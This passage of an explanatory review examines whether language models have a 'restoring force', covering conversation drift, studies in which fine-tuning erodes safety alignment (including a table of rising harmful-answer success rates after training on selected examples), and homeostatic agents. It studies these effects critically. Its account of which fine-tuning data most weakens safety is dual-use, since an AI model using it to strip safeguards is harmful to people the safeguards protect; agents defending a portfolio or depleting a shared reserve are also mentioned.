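Neither drift score measures effort. To measure it, researchers could count sales, database queries and reasoning tokens per quarter while increasing the pressure in steps. An agent that worked harder to keep the same portfolio would be defending it, whereas an unchanged amount of work might only mean that the agent was ignoring its emails.

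### Does conversation drift have a restoring force?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied drift in ordinary conversations. At each turn, they measured how much a model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for staying on goal. The difference fluctuated around a level instead of continuing to grow. Reminding the model of its goal lowered this level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B.

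Independent noise around a fixed level always tends to fall after a high value and rise after a low one, even though nothing pulls it back. After a die lands on six, for example, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a one it is 2.5 higher. Dongre and colleagues infer a "restoring force" because the difference followed this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't establish one. Part of the level around which the difference varied may also just reflect that Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models, since the difference changed little from early to late turns in the simulated customer conversations.

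The effect of the reminders is more informative. They were a lasting change in the conditions, and they moved the level, as more rain moves the level of a lake. That fits both a settling point and weak regulation, and Dongre and colleagues did not measure effort. A more direct test for a restoring force would be to insert several off-goal replies into a conversation and watch the model continue, as Menon and colleagues did with the portfolio.

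### Sliding back after retraining

In all of these experiments, the model's weights stay fixed. Other researchers have changed the weights and found that models seem to return toward their earlier state. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then use much smaller sets of examples to make it helpful and safe (alignment). A little further training can undo alignment, even if the new examples are harmless.

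In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide what they call *elasticity* into two parts. *Resistance* is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. *Rebound* is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour, and to return faster the more alignment training it has had.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during alignment. They trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones. Going back was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by loss, which is lower when a model predicts its training text better. The differences ranged from tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the earlier copies may simply have written more predictable answers. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help rule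 this out.

Researchers tested for rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with the most positive training started with the best scores, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Ji and colleagues' explanation describes a balance, not a defended set point. They treat the model as a compressed record of all its training data. Adding a small new dataset makes the record of each older dataset less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is inversely proportional to the older dataset's size. If there is a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, the record of the alignment data loses about a thousand times as much accuracy as the record of the pretraining data. Ji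 and colleagues compare the datasets to springs, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring, which stretches less.

In Ji and colleagues' rebound experiment, the researchers gave the training algorithm examples of the opposite behaviour, and the algorithm changed the model's weights. An aligned model whose weights are fixed does not return to its earlier behaviour by itself, so the results do not require the running model to make any effort to restore that behaviour. Opening a window in a heated room and then closing it tests whether the heater restores the temperature. The rebound procedure is more like warming a room with one machine and then cooling it with another.

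### Two forces that add up to an error

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the slide as a contest between a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current behaviour, and a "driving force", which depends on the training data. A simple case shows what the two amount to. Suppose the model answers a dangerous request with a single word, either a refusal or an agreement, and training on this request affects only the answer to this request. Let *P* be the probability that the model refuses and *p* the share of refusals in the training data. Huang and colleagues' equations then give

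rebound = 1 − 2*P*

driving = 2*p* − 1

The probability of refusing, *P*, changes in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*) times the sum of the two forces. That sum is 2(*p* − *P*), where *p* is the share of refusals in the data, so *P* moves towards *p*. If the model refuses 90% of the time, the rebound force is −0.8. Data with 90% refusals add a driving force of +0.8, so the refusal rate stays the same. Data with no refusals add a driving force of −1, so the model starts to refuse less. The rebound force alone would pull the model towards refusing half the time, whatever it did after pretraining.

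In this simple case, the current data determine where the model's behaviour settles. The training algorithm works like a regulator, since it measures an error and changes the weights to reduce it, but its target is the data, not the pretrained behaviour.

Huang and colleagues found that models trained to give safe answers lost their safety when they were then trained on unsafe ones, and that models trained to misbehave recovered within a few steps of training on good answers. A defended set point would also pull a model back from either side, but here the new data caused the reversal each time.

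One test by Huang and colleagues comes closer to removing the push. After safety training, they trained models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that has little to do with safety. The models still became less safe, and did so faster if their safety examples had been very similar to one another. However, the researchers had also trained every model on Alpaca before the experiment began. The second round was not a neutral way to remove the push, because it repeated data that had helped to produce the starting behaviour.

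### Is the amount of data enough to explain the slide?

If a balance between amounts of data were the whole explanation, equal amounts of new data should cause roughly equal slides. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) held the amount constant at 3,000 instructions, drawn from a harmless set of 15,000. They made three selections: a random one, one of instructions that would cause the largest changes to the model's weights, and one of instructions that would cause medium changes. The table shows how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded after training on each selection.

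| Training data | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 3,000 examples calling for medium changes | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 3,000 examples calling for the largest changes | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples that called for the largest weight changes also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, so the amount of new data does not by itself determine how far a model slides back. This does not rule out an equilibrium, because an example that changes the weights more also pushes the model harder. Bach and colleagues report that limiting the size of each change did not solve the problem, which suggests that the content of the examples matters too. Many of the harmful examples had very short answers, whereas the aligned models tended to write longer ones.

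Ji and colleagues' rebound results are also hard to explain as a simple balance. In the spring analogy, more alignment data should make the spring stiffer and the drop smaller, but the models with the most positive training fell furthest. A single leaking quantity can't explain the results either. If two lakes differ only in depth, the deeper one falls faster but never becomes shallower than the other.

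The score must therefore leave out something about the model's state. Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. They trained models, reversed the training until scores were back near the starting point, and then repeated the original training. Models that had spent longer in the first round learned faster the second time, despite starting from similar scores. Similarly, if two rooms have equally cold air, the one with warmer walls will heat up sooner. Traces of past training can therefore speed a model's return to an earlier state even if the model has no set point.

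### Changing the environment and measuring effort

A short literature search found no 2026 study that changed one property of a trained agent's environment, tracked a level, and measured the agent's effort to hold it. Two studies from that year did some of these things.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) put five language models in a grid game with a limited view, unreliable observations and changing conditions. It varied these difficulties one at a time and recorded how the agents divided their actions between moving, gathering information and taking risks. More noise sometimes helped, because it changed how an agent explored. The recorded actions give a measure of effort, and the difficulties serve as environmental parameters, but winning a game is not a level that an agent can hold.

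*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies several language-model agents that draw on a shared energy reserve that renews itself. The environmental parameter is the reserve level at which renewal is fastest, which differs between conditions. The experiment tests whether agents that protect their own supply push the reserve below that level. To test whether the agents defend any level, researchers could remove some of the reserve without warning and see whether the agents draw less than they did before.

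The homeostatic agent that Laurencon and colleagues built started with very little of its two resources and ran short while it explored. After more training, it went straight to the resources and kept both near their set points, however long the run lasted. This result does not show whether the trained agent would hold the same levels if the resources drained faster.

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to eating. It drew on nutritional geometry, a method biologists use to study how animals balance several nutrients when their food changes. In a simulation, researchers can dilute the food, freeze the model's weights and count every bite.
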